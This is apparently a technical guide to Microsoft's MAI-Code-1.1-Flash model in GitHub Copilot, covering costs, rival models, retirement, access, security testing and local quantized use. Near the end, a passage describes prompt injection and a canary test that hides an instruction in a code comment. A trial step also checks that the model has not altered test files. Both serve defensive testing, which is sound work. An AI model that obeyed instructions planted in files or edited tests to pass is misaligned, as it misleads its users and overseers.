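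Including human time greatly changes the total cost. Suppose a team gives the model 100 tasks, each with one session like the example. A developer whose time costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each result. The model solves 70 tasks, and the developer spends half an hour correcting each of the other 30.

| Cost of 100 tasks | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $17.40 | $4.64 |
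| Checking | $500.00 | $500.00 |
| Correction | $900.00 | $900.00 |
| **Total** | **$1,417.40** | **$1,404.64** |
| Cost per solved task | $14.17 | $14.05 |

The price cut saves less than 1% of the total. If the model solved one more of the 100 tasks, the team would save $30 in correction costs, more than twice the $12.76 it saves from the price cut. For work that a person checks, a small difference in pass rate therefore matters more than a large difference in price.

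The price matters more when software does most of the checking. Suppose an agent works alone and keeps only the changes that pass a project's tests. With the same 70 successes and no human time, a solved task costs 6.6 cents at the new prices and 24.9 cents at the old ones. But tests miss some errors, and Microsoft AI advises developers to review the model's code as well as test it.

Cheap attempts also make it tempting to rerun the model instead of correcting its work by hand. In the example, a second attempt costs about $5, nearly all of it for checking, and saves $30 if it works, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is more than about one in six. That chance may be lower than the model's usual pass rate, because a task the model has already failed is probably harder than average.

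## Choosing between it and competing models

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash seems to have been the cheapest small model in Copilot for a typical session when Microsoft released it in August 2026. By late October, two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, cost half as much. Microsoft released successors in November, and GitHub will remove MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on 18 December, so most Copilot users now need to choose a replacement.

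### Prices in August

Most rivals' prices didn't change over the summer. GitHub listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano at the same prices in November as in June. The Indiana Office of Technology's October price guide for state agencies listed GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini at their June prices.

On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, the company's small model from July, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. GitHub (2026) bills Luna at OpenAI's list price, so the cut should have reached Copilot too. Twelve days after the cut, Microsoft launched MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at the same prices. If Microsoft had not cut its own price, it would have been charging 3.75 times as much as OpenAI, so it probably had Luna's price in mind.

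The table gives prices per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of the nine-call session used earlier, which has 80,000 new input tokens, 320,000 cached input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

| Model, August 2026 | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Session, in AI credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.20 | $0.02 | none | $1.20 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $0.02 | none | $1.25 | 4.7 |
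| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $1.20 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $0.025 | none | $2.00 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | none | $4.50 | 17.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.25 | $5.00 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (June price) | $1.50 | $0.15 | none | $9.00 | 34.8 |

Cache write is the rate for storing text for the model to reuse at the next step. In its own billing, Anthropic charges this rate instead of the input rate for that text. The table assumes that Copilot does the same for both companies' models and stores all the new input. If Copilot charged both rates, the session would cost 6.6 credits with GPT-5.6 Luna and 31.2 with Haiku 4.5, but the models would stay in the same order.

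Google's price for August is the least certain. Copilot also offered Gemini 3.6 Flash in August and had added Gemini 3.7 Flash by the end of the month. Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output in October, but that was a promotional rate and may not have applied in August.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, but far cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5, the two models in Microsoft's benchmark comparison. It also used fewer tokens than those two. Based on the figures in Microsoft AI's model card, the output for each solved SWE-Bench Verified task cost about 1.4 cents with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, 6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini and 15 cents with Haiku 4.5.

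### Prices in late November

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Neither was in GitHub's September list of available models. On 19 October, GitHub (2026) recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-5.4 mini, and by late October Indiana's guide listed both models at their current prices. So MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was the cheapest for at most eleven weeks.

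These are the prices in GitHub's late-November list, with the same session:

| Model, November 2026 | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Session, in AI credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 | 2.3 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.20 | $0.02 | none | $1.20 | 4.6 |
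| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $0.02 | none | $1.25 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $1.20 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (promotional) | $0.75 | $0.075 | none | $3.75 | 15.9 |

Haiku 5.5 is cheap only for calls with up to 100,000 tokens of input. Above that, all its rates are five times as high, so output costs $2.50. The example session stays under the limit because its last and largest call has 80,000 tokens of input, but a longer session crosses it. In the next table, every call adds the same amount of new text and output as in the example.

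| AI credits per session | 9 calls | 18 calls | 27 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 4.6 | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3 | 15.1 | 33.9 |

Haiku 5.5 becomes more expensive than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at the fourteenth call. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates also rise above 200,000 input tokens, which affects the last five calls of the longest session. GPT-6 Luna's rates don't rise until 272,000 tokens, so it stays at the lower rates throughout.

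### When token use changes the order

These comparisons assume that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more overall if it writes more or takes more steps.

GPT-6 Luna would rarely write enough extra output to cancel out its lower price. In the nine-call session, it could write 66,000 tokens, more than three times as many as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, before it cost more. Extra calls affect the cost more because each one resends the earlier text. GPT-6 Luna stays cheaper than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's nine-call session if it finishes within 16 calls, and Haiku 5.5 does if it finishes within 12.

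GPT-5.6 Luna has nearly the same prices as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash but could cost more per session if it generates more tokens. In the July study of Copilot users, Luna generated roughly twice as many tokens per commit as the older MAI-Code-1-Flash, though possibly on harder work. If the same ratio held against MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, Luna's session would cost about 7.3 credits instead of 5.0, which is 58% more than the Microsoft model's 4.6.

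### How good the newer small models are

GPT-6 Luna costs 2.3 cents less than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on the example session. At the earlier figure of $30 per correction, one extra failure in about 1,300 tasks would cancel out the saving. The choice therefore depends mostly on quality, but there is little evidence about which model is better.

The most useful score for comparison is GPT-5.6 Luna's 79.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, measured by Vals AI. Microsoft reported 62.9% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, using a different harness. OpenAI says Luna beats Claude Fable 5, a much larger Anthropic model, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, while costing almost 99% less per task. That result is OpenAI's own and isn't specific to coding, but together with the Vals AI score it suggests that Luna is the stronger model.

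GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.6 Luna but costs about half as much, so it may be a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Luna's score is therefore not a reliable guide to how well GPT-6 Luna performs. Nobody appears to have published a test that includes both MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and either GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

### MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash

Microsoft released two successors on 17 November. GitHub recommends MAI Code 2 for complex work such as deep debugging and changes across many files, and MAI Code 2 Flash for explanations, small edits and routine fixes. MAI Code 2 Flash is the natural replacement for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

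Microsoft AI says that MAI Code 2 Flash matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Haiku 5.5 at 20%. Its product page, *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, claims 12% higher performance than Haiku 5.5. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash*, Microsoft ran the comparison in Copilot's command-line tool on three benchmarks of routine coding tasks, and the costs are based on a promotional price that is half the normal one.

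Based on the same results, MAI Code 2 Flash would cost 30% more than GPT-6 Luna and 60% less than Haiku 5.5 at its normal price. It is therefore cheaper than GPT-6 Luna only at the promotional price.

Microsoft's figures are also indirect evidence that GPT-6 Luna is a better choice than Haiku 5.5. If MAI Code 2 Flash cost 65% as much per task as GPT-6 Luna and 20% as much as Haiku 5.5, then Haiku 5.5 cost 3.25 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. The two have the same token prices up to 100,000 input tokens, so Haiku 5.5 either used many more tokens or often went over that limit. Going over the limit could explain the difference by itself, since Haiku 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much as GPT-6 Luna in the 18-call session above and 3.7 times as much in the 27-call one.

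Microsoft hasn't given a price per token for MAI Code 2 Flash, and GitHub's late-November price list doesn't include either successor. If the 65% figure held for the nine-call session, MAI Code 2 Flash would cost about 1.5 credits now and 3.0 after the promotion, compared with 4.6 for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

There is more detail about MAI Code 2. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives its promotional price as $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output until 17 May 2027, and twice that afterwards. He also lists Microsoft's results on the four benchmarks behind its main claim:

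| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.31 | $6.31 |

Microsoft sums this up as 96% of the performance of Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's large models, at 5% of the cost. The performance figure is an average, and the gap is 14 points on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov describes as testing complex work across a whole repository. MAI Code 2 leads by 6 points on Terminal-Bench, but that is only about one standard error if Microsoft ran each model once.

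The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much per token as MAI Code 2 does at the promotional price, but it cost 20 times as much per task, so it probably used about two and a half times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs four times as much per token as MAI Code 2, but MAI Code 2 cost 40% as much per task rather than 25%, which suggests that it used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Sol. After the promotion, MAI Code 2 would cost about 80% as much per task as Sol for a slightly lower average score.

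All of these results come from Microsoft. TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2 and says Microsoft has not yet tuned the new models for very long agent tasks or fundamental science research.

MAI Code 2 Flash is available on every Copilot plan, including Free and Student, while MAI Code 2 requires Pro or higher. Subscribers on annual plans can use both. Outside Copilot, Microsoft offers MAI Code 2 Flash in a limited preview on Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. Microsoft has also promised both models on OpenRouter, Vercel and several other services, without giving dates.

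### Retirement dates

GitHub will remove MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from Copilot 129 days after adding it. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten models that GitHub will remove between 16 November and 18 December. GitHub turns on the replacements automatically unless an organization's administrators have switched off that default.

Most of the small models that competed with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in August are also being removed. In the dates below, those for October 2 come from GitHub (2026), those for October 19 from its later notice, and those for December from KIberblick's *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (2026).

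| Model | Leaves Copilot | GitHub's suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 October | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 mini | 19 October | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 December | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen respectively |

Individual subscribers on annual plans keep Haiku 4.5. For everyone else, moving to Haiku 5.5 cuts the price of the example session by 90%. For Gemini users, moving to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would raise the session's price from 15.9 credits to 29.4.

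A team that builds a process around one of Microsoft's small models should expect to retest it often. MAI-Code-1-Flash lasted 100 days, and GitHub removed it 30 days after its successor came out. GitHub is keeping MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for 31 days after the release of its successor. If MAI Code 2 Flash lasts as long as its predecessors did, it will leave Copilot in February or March 2027, before the promotional price of MAI Code 2 ends.

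### Which model for which work

For routine edits, teams have no strong reason to stay with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash until its last day. MAI Code 2 Flash is the obvious model to try first, particularly for people on the Free plan, and GPT-6 Luna is a good alternative with a known price. Haiku 5.5 costs the same as GPT-6 Luna if sessions stay short. A team can judge the quality of these models better by trying them on a few of its own finished tasks than by relying on any figure published so far.

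GPT-5.6 Luna and MAI Code 2 have higher published scores than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on terminal tasks. If a team ran 100 tasks and Luna used twice as much output as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, Luna would add about $2.70 to the bill. If Luna also solved 16 more tasks, as the two Terminal-Bench scores suggest, the team would save $480 in corrections, or $30 each. The 16 is doubtful because the harnesses differed, but a single extra success would cover Luna's added cost. MAI Code 2 scored 22 points higher than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on the same benchmark, a gap of more than three standard errors, although Microsoft ran MAI Code 2 at its highest reasoning setting and may have used a different harness.

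The evidence on screenshots is much weaker. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 mini at building web apps from images, but GPT-5.4 mini is no longer available and the newer small models have no published score on that test. Microsoft says that in a blind comparison, 258 reviewers preferred MAI Code 2's user interfaces to GPT-6.1 Sol's 64% of the time. The result is probably not due to chance, but it measures how much people liked the pages, not how closely they matched a screenshot. MAI Code 2 is worth trying for a new design.

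GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest choice for long contexts. Above 272,000 input tokens, its input rates double and its output rate rises by half, but MAI-Code-1.1-Flash can't take that much text. Haiku 5.5 is a poor choice because of its 100,000-token limit. This advice is based only on price, because no published test shows how accurately these small models work when their context is nearly full.

Hard problems can justify a much more expensive model. The nine-call session would cost about 43 credits with GPT-6.1 Sol, 86 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 166 with Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 would cost 82 cents more than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. If a failure costs $30 of a developer's time, Opus is worth the extra money when it raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points, and Fable when it raises it by about 5. A hard problem may need a session that costs ten times as much with both Opus and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash,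 and then Opus would have to raise the chance by 27 points. A rise that large is plausible for a bug that a small model almost never solves, but not for a routine fix.

Developers may also be able to pay for the large model only where it helps. OpenAI suggests using a large model to resolve the uncertain parts and write a plan, and a small one to carry it out. Having Opus 5.5 read 20,000 tokens of code and write a 2,000-token plan would cost 14 credits. GPT-6 Luna could then do the nine-call session in a fresh conversation for another 2.3 credits. The total would be less than a fifth of the cost of using Opus for the whole session, provided the plan is clear enough for the small model to follow.

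## Getting access and what to check first

Copilot users can use MAI-Code-1.1-Flash until 18 December 2026. Most paying subscribers can choose it, while Free and Student users get it only when GitHub picks it for them. Microsoft also lists the model on Foundry, its cloud service, but gives no price there. Microsoft ran security tests before the release but hasn't published the scores, so teams need to check the security of the model's code themselves.

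### Access by plan

| Copilot plan | Can the user choose the model? | Can auto model selection use it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Student | No | Yes | None |
| Pro, Pro+, Max | Yes | Yes | None |
| Business, Enterprise | Yes | Yes | The organization's policy must allow it |

Users with access to the model can select it in the model picker, the chat window's menu of models. In Copilot's command-line tool, they can switch models with the `/model` command, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026).

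Free and Student users can only select "Auto", but they can see which model answered. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, the model's name appears when the user hovers over the response in an editor or on GitHub's website. The command-line tool shows it in the terminal, and the cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, shows it at the end of its response.

Auto model selection chooses a model based on which ones are running well at that moment and, in some tools, how hard the task is. In June, it used task difficulty in Visual Studio Code but not in JetBrains editors, Eclipse or Xcode, so a simple request in Visual Studio Code is probably more likely to reach a small model. GitHub avoids switching models in the middle of a session because the new model can't reuse the cached text. A user who wants a different model can start a new conversation, but no setting guarantees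 that Auto will choose MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

The successor, MAI Code 2 Flash, should be easier to get. GitHub lists Free and Student among the plans that include it and doesn't say they are limited to auto model selection, so users on those plans can probably choose the model themselves.

### Supported tools

GitHub lists ten places to use MAI-Code-1.1-Flash:

- **Editors:** Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains editors, Eclipse and Xcode
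- **GitHub's own apps and website:** the GitHub Copilot app, GitHub Mobile and Copilot Chat on GitHub
- **Agents and the command line:** Copilot cloud agent and Copilot CLI

Copilot CLI belongs on this list, although an outdated sentence in Microsoft AI's model card still describes support for it as planned. GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces* (2026) shows that the previous model had already worked in Copilot CLI since June.

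### What administrators need to do

At launch, Business and Enterprise administrators had to turn on a policy for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash before anyone in their organization could use it. Since 26 August, two weeks after launch, generally available models that an administrator has never configured have followed a setting called "Default availability for released models", according to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*. The setting is on unless an administrator turns it off, and it applies to existing models as well as new ones.

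The new rule probably covers MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, though GitHub described the model in its launch notice as "rolling out", not generally available. Hyrax (2026), a software company, lists only two exceptions to the rule: open-weight models such as DeepSeek, and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement. Microsoft's model seems to be neither, so many organizations may have had it since late August without anyone deciding to enable it.

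An administrator who wants to be sure can set the model's own policy, which overrides the default. Besides turning a model on or off, enterprises can make it "Optional" and assign it to particular teams, which is a convenient way to limit a trial to a few developers.

GitHub advises administrators to check their own Copilot settings to confirm that a policy has taken effect. The model should then appear in the picker in Visual Studio Code and on GitHub's website. Turning the model off also removes it from auto model selection, which follows the same policies.

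Organizations that turned off the default setting also need to enable MAI Code 2 Flash before 18 December. Otherwise, as KBY Technologies points out, their developers will lose the old model without getting the new one.

### If the model does not appear

1. **Check the date.** After 18 December, the model will be gone from every version of Copilot, and no setting will bring it back.
2. **Check the plan.** Free and Student users won't find the model in the picker even when everything works.
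3. **Check the account.** A developer may have both a personal subscription and a seat from an employer, with different models available on each.
4. **Ask the administrator.** The policy may be off, or the enterprise may have made the model optional and left out the developer's team.
5. **Try another tool.** If the model is missing from only one editor, the Copilot extension there may need an update. If it is missing from the cloud agent, GitHub's website or the mobile app, the cause may be a separate policy. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would bring these three under a single policy.
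6. **Look at GitHub's status page.** One model can fail while the rest of Copilot works. GitHub's *Degraded Availability for MAI Code 2 Flash in Copilot* (2026) reports a case from November.

### Access through Foundry and other providers

Microsoft AI lists MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in Foundry's catalogue as a preview, with a context window of 256,000 tokens and up to 64,000 tokens of output. The entry describes it as a "chat completion" model, a type that normally has an API through which a developer's software can send a conversation and receive the next reply. Microsoft also advertises pay-as-you-go use for the group of models that includes this one.

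Developers can therefore probably call the model through an API on Foundry, but Microsoft hasn't said who is eligible. It restricts access to the preview of MAI Code 2 Flash and may do the same here. Anyone with an Azure account can find out by trying to deploy the model from its catalogue entry.

The catalogue entry has no price, and the model card lists it only as "To be finalized". The best guess is Copilot's price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, because GitHub says it bills the model at "provider list pricing" and the provider is Microsoft. Teams should confirm this before budgeting for heavy use.

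No other company appears to sell access to the model. The outside services that Microsoft has named, such as OpenRouter, are for its successors.

GitHub's retirement notice covers only Copilot, and Microsoft hasn't announced an end date for the model on Foundry. It may stay there after 18 December, but building a product on a preview is risky because Microsoft can change or withdraw it. Developers who use the API also have to supply their own harness, whereas Microsoft ran its benchmarks with Copilot's harness.

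### Licence terms

The terms depend on where the customer bought Copilot. Customers who bought it from GitHub are bound by GitHub's customer agreement or terms of service, and by its terms for generative AI. Those who bought it through Microsoft are bound by the Microsoft licence agreement and the product terms for GitHub. Both groups must also follow GitHub's acceptable use policies and Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services, which forbid uses such as generating harmful or unlawful content.

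According to the model card, the model is intended for commercial use within Copilot, and other terms may apply elsewhere. A company that has approved Copilot should therefore read the terms again before using the model on Foundry. Whether Microsoft may train on a user's prompts depends on the plan and, for individuals, on whether they have opted out, rather than on these terms.

### What the safety tests cover

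Microsoft AI says in the model card that three security tests, CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo, assessed whether the model withstands attacks, avoids adding vulnerabilities and follows secure coding standards. It gives no scores, no versions and no comparison with other models.

CyberSecEval is a set of tests from Meta. The first version measured how often a model writes insecure code and how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack. Later versions added tests, including one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Microsoft may have run all of these or only some.

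It is less certain what the other two names refer to. Researchers at JPMorgan Chase published a benchmark called CyberBench, which tests knowledge of computer security with tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and summarizing security texts. A good score on it wouldn't show that a model writes safe code. SecRepo is probably short for SecRepoBench, where a model fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The code must work and not contain a known vulnerability. This test is the closest to what a developer needs to know, but a good score would be weak evidence that the model writes safe code for a website in C# or JavaScript.

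Microsoft AI ran further safety tests with its filters on. Those results may not apply to copies of the model that run without the filters, such as the downloadable version.

A team still has to find out how often the model adds vulnerabilities when it writes code in the team's languages and frameworks. Typical ones are a database query built from unchecked user input, a page that doesn't check the user's permissions, and a password written into the code. The team also needs to check new dependencies, because a model may add a package that is outdated or doesn't exist.

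Prompt injection needs its own test, since an agent reads many files its user has never opened. A simple test is to hide a harmless instruction in a code comment, such as "create a file called `canary.txt`", then ask for an unrelated bug fix. If the file appears, the model followed text it should have treated as data. The test is best run in an isolated copy of the project without real passwords or keys.

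### A short trial

A team that wants a Copilot model for 2027 should run this trial with MAI Code 2 Flash. Testing MAI-Code-1.1-Flash makes sense only if the team plans to use it on Foundry or on its own machines, and the team should test it where it plans to use it.

1. **Set the acceptance threshold.** Write down how many tasks the model must solve and which faults would rule it out. A threshold chosen after the results are in tends to be one that the favourite passes.
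2. **Pick at least 20 past tasks with known fixes.** Prepare them as in the speed comparison, with the old code restored and the later history deleted. Include a few that involve logins, file uploads or database queries. Use a private repository if possible, or fixes from after August 2026, when training ended, because the model may have seen older public ones.
3. **Run each task three times.** Use the tool that the team will use in practice, and start each attempt from a clean copy.
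4. **Run the tests.** Include those that the developers wrote for the real fix, and check that the model hasn't changed any test files.
5. **Scan for security problems.** Scan the code before and after the change, so that old problems don't count against the model. GitHub offers secret scanning, which finds passwords and keys, and AI Scan, which looks for vulnerabilities in languages that its older tool, CodeQL, doesn't support.
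6. **Have a person review every change.** The reviewer should compare it with the known fix and, if the trial includes several models, shouldn't know which one wrote it.

The scan and the review catch problems that tests miss. Suppose the task is to add a search box to a customer list. The model's code finds the right customers and passes every test, but it pastes the search text directly into a database query. An attacker could type a command into the box and read the whole database.

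The threshold can come from the time the model saves. If correcting a failed attempt takes as long as doing the task by hand, the model saves time when its success rate is above:

minimum success rate = time to check the model's work ÷ time to do the task by hand

If checking the model's work takes five minutes, it needs a 17% success rate to break even on a half-hour task and a 50% success rate on a ten-minute task. The small edits this model is meant for therefore need a higher success rate than longer jobs.

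The trial's threshold should be higher than that minimum, to allow for luck. Suppose the minimum is 50%, and a task counts as solved if at least two of its three attempts pass the tests, the scan and the review. A model that solves half of such tasks on average would solve 14 or more out of 20 only about 6% of the time, so 14 is a reasonable threshold. This is strict, though, because a model that solves 70% on average would fail about 40% of the time. With 40 tasks and a threshold of 26, that model would fail only about 20% of the time.

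A trial of twenty tasks with three attempts each takes 60 sessions, which would cost less than $3 with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at the price of the earlier example session. Reviewing each session for five minutes would take five hours, or $300 at $60 an hour, so reviewers' time limits the size of the trial more than the model's price does.

Sixty attempts are too few to rule out rare security faults. Even if none of them adds a serious vulnerability, the model could still add one in about 5% of its changes. A team that accepts the model should therefore keep scanning and reviewing the code it writes after the trial.

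## Running the model on one's own machine

On 7 October 2026, Microsoft released a compressed version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash that developers can download and run without paying per token. It scores close to the cloud version on benchmarks. It uses up to 75.5 GB of memory, so in practice it needs a computer with about 128 GB, such as a $5,900 laptop.

Few people will save money by running the model locally, because the cloud version is cheap. A developer who ran 20 sessions every working day would need about 25 years to recover the price of the laptop. A better reason to run the model locally is to keep code on one's own machine.

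### What Microsoft released

Microsoft AI updated its August announcement to say that the model can be downloaded, and it recommends more than 120 GB of memory for the best performance. *Local AI in GitHub Copilot* (El Bruno, 2026), which describes running the model at home, refers readers to Microsoft's MAI-Code repository on GitHub for model releases and updates. The Copilot desktop app can also download the model.

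The announcement doesn't name a licence, and the terms in the August model card are for Copilot customers. A company should read the licence that comes with the download before it uses the model commercially, modifies it or passes it on.

It is also unclear whether the local version accepts images. Microsoft AI says that it keeps the full context window of 256,000 tokens and has "comparable coding performance", but doesn't mention images. IT之家's *微软宣布Copilot混合推理架构* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives 137 billion parameters for the local version, 1 billion fewer than the cloud version has. The June model, which handled only text, also had 137 billion, so Microsoft may have left the image encoder out of the local version. The difference could also come from rounding or counting.

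llama.cpp, the open-source program that runs the model locally, normally loads the image component from a separate file. A developer can look for such a file in the download, or attach a screenshot that contains a made-up word and ask the model to read it.

### How 276 GB became 53 GB

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. The cloud version uses 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, so its 138 billion weights take up 276 GB. With 3 bits, a weight can have only eight values. Suppose the weights in a group can take the values −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.3. A weight of 0.137 is then stored as 0.1, and this small error affects every calculation that uses the weight.

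Some weights tolerate such errors better than others, so developers often give the sensitive ones more bits. Microsoft used a mixture like this. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다*, the most detailed press report on the release, gives an average of about 3.3 bits per weight. The size is then:

138 billion × 3.3 ÷ 8 = 56.9 billion bytes

This is 56.9 decimal gigabytes (1 billion bytes each), or 53.0 of the binary gigabytes that Windows displays (about 1.074 billion bytes each). Microsoft's 53 GB is therefore probably binary, while its 276 GB is decimal. If 53 GB were decimal, the average would be only 3.1 bits per weight. Measured in the same units, the compressed model is 79% smaller than the original.

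### Why it needs more memory than its weights

For every token in the conversation, each attention layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The model uses them to relate each new token to the earlier ones. Recomputing them at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Copilot's cloud service does the same, which is why reused input costs less there.

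The cache grows with the context. According to 송, memory use peaks at 75.5 GB with a context of 256,000 tokens, 22.5 GB more than the weights need. That extra memory comes to about 90 kilobytes per token, but the cache must use somewhat less, since the software also needs working memory.

In El Bruno's test, the cache didn't fit on the graphics cards. He had four NVIDIA T4 cards with 16 GB of memory each, and hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory. The weights took up 52 of the cards' 64 GB, which left 12 GB. The app had set the context size to the maximum, so llama.cpp tried to reserve the whole cache at startup and ran out of memory before he had typed anything.

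El Bruno got the model running after he reduced the context, moved the cache to ordinary memory and let the software set how much of the model to put on the graphics cards, so the smaller context may not have solved the problem alone. With these settings, the model took 95 seconds to answer a greeting. He suggests trying a context of 32,768 tokens, or 16,384 if that is still too many. At 32,768 tokens, the cache is an eighth of its full size, or less than 3 GB.

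A small context limits agentic coding. The typical Copilot call has 68,000 tokens of input, which wouldn't fit in either of the context sizes El Bruno suggests.

The laptops Microsoft had in mind use NVIDIA's RTX Spark chip, whose processor and graphics unit share a single pool of up to 128 GB of memory. The operating system, the editor and the developer's own programs also need part of this memory, so the Copilot app limits the model's share. *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM* (mniehaus, 2026) describes a 128 GB machine on which the app found 102 GB available and limited the model to 80% of that, or about 82 GB, which is enough for the full context. In the same proportion, a 96 GB machine would offer about 61 GB, enough for the weights but not for the full context. A 64 GB machine would offer about 41 GB, less than the weights alone require.

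### Scores after compression

Microsoft ran its tests on 5 October, two days before the release. According to 송, it ran the 3.3-bit model in a version of llama.cpp for Windows on ARM processors, with NVIDIA's CUDA software. The cloud scores come from the August model card. Microsoft tested Unsloth's compressed version of GPT OSS 120B, an older open model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Cloud version | Local version | GPT OSS 120B |
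|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (500 tasks) | 72.6%, 363 tasks | 70.8%, 354 tasks | 32.0%, 160 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 62.9%, 56 tasks | 66.3%, 59 tasks | 23.6%, 21 tasks |

The local version solved nine fewer tasks than the cloud version on the first benchmark and three more on the second. Both differences are well within the range of chance, so the Terminal-Bench result doesn't show that compression improved the model. The 송 headline that the local version overtook the cloud version on terminal tasks matches the scores but overstates what they show.

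The results rule out serious damage, since a loss of 20 percentage points would almost certainly have shown up on SWE-Bench Verified. A loss of 5 points might not have shown up, and it would matter to someone who corrects the failures by hand. The tests of the two versions were also two months apart, and their settings may have differed.

One wrong character in a name or a tool request can make a coding step fail, so Microsoft argues that developers should judge a compressed model by the tasks it completes, not just by the memory it saves. A team with access to both versions can compare them on its own tasks until 18 December.

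### How fast it runs

*Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) reports a median of 51.12 tokens per second on an RTX Spark computer with 120,000 tokens of input. IT之家 reports 40 to 63 tokens per second for inputs of 2,000 to 256,000 tokens. Speeds are presumably lower for longer inputs, because the model has to read more of the cache for each new token.

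The main limit on speed is how fast the computer can read the weights from memory. If 6.8 billion parameters are active, it reads about 2.8 GB of compressed weights for each token, compared with 13.6 GB at 16 bits, so compression saves time as well as memory. Both 송 and IT之家 give the 6.8 billion figure in their reports on the local version, while the August card gives 5 billion. Microsoft may have counted differently, for example by including parts of the model that the card's figure left out.

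Microsoft also uses speculative decoding, in which a much smaller draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Suppose the draft model proposes `return total / count`. The main model might accept everything up to the slash and replace `count` with `n`. One pass through the main model's weights then produces several tokens instead of a single token. A wrong prediction wastes a little computation but doesn't lower the quality of the output, because the main model checks every token. The method suits code because much of it is predictable.

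The benefit is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one, because tokens checked together may need different experts, and the computer then has to read more weights.

The local version reads input at 923.5 tokens per second with a 64,000-token context and 769.8 with 128,000, according to 송. At those rates, the shorter input takes 69 seconds to read and the longer one almost three minutes. The cache avoids repeating this at every step, but opening a long conversation after a restart could be slow.

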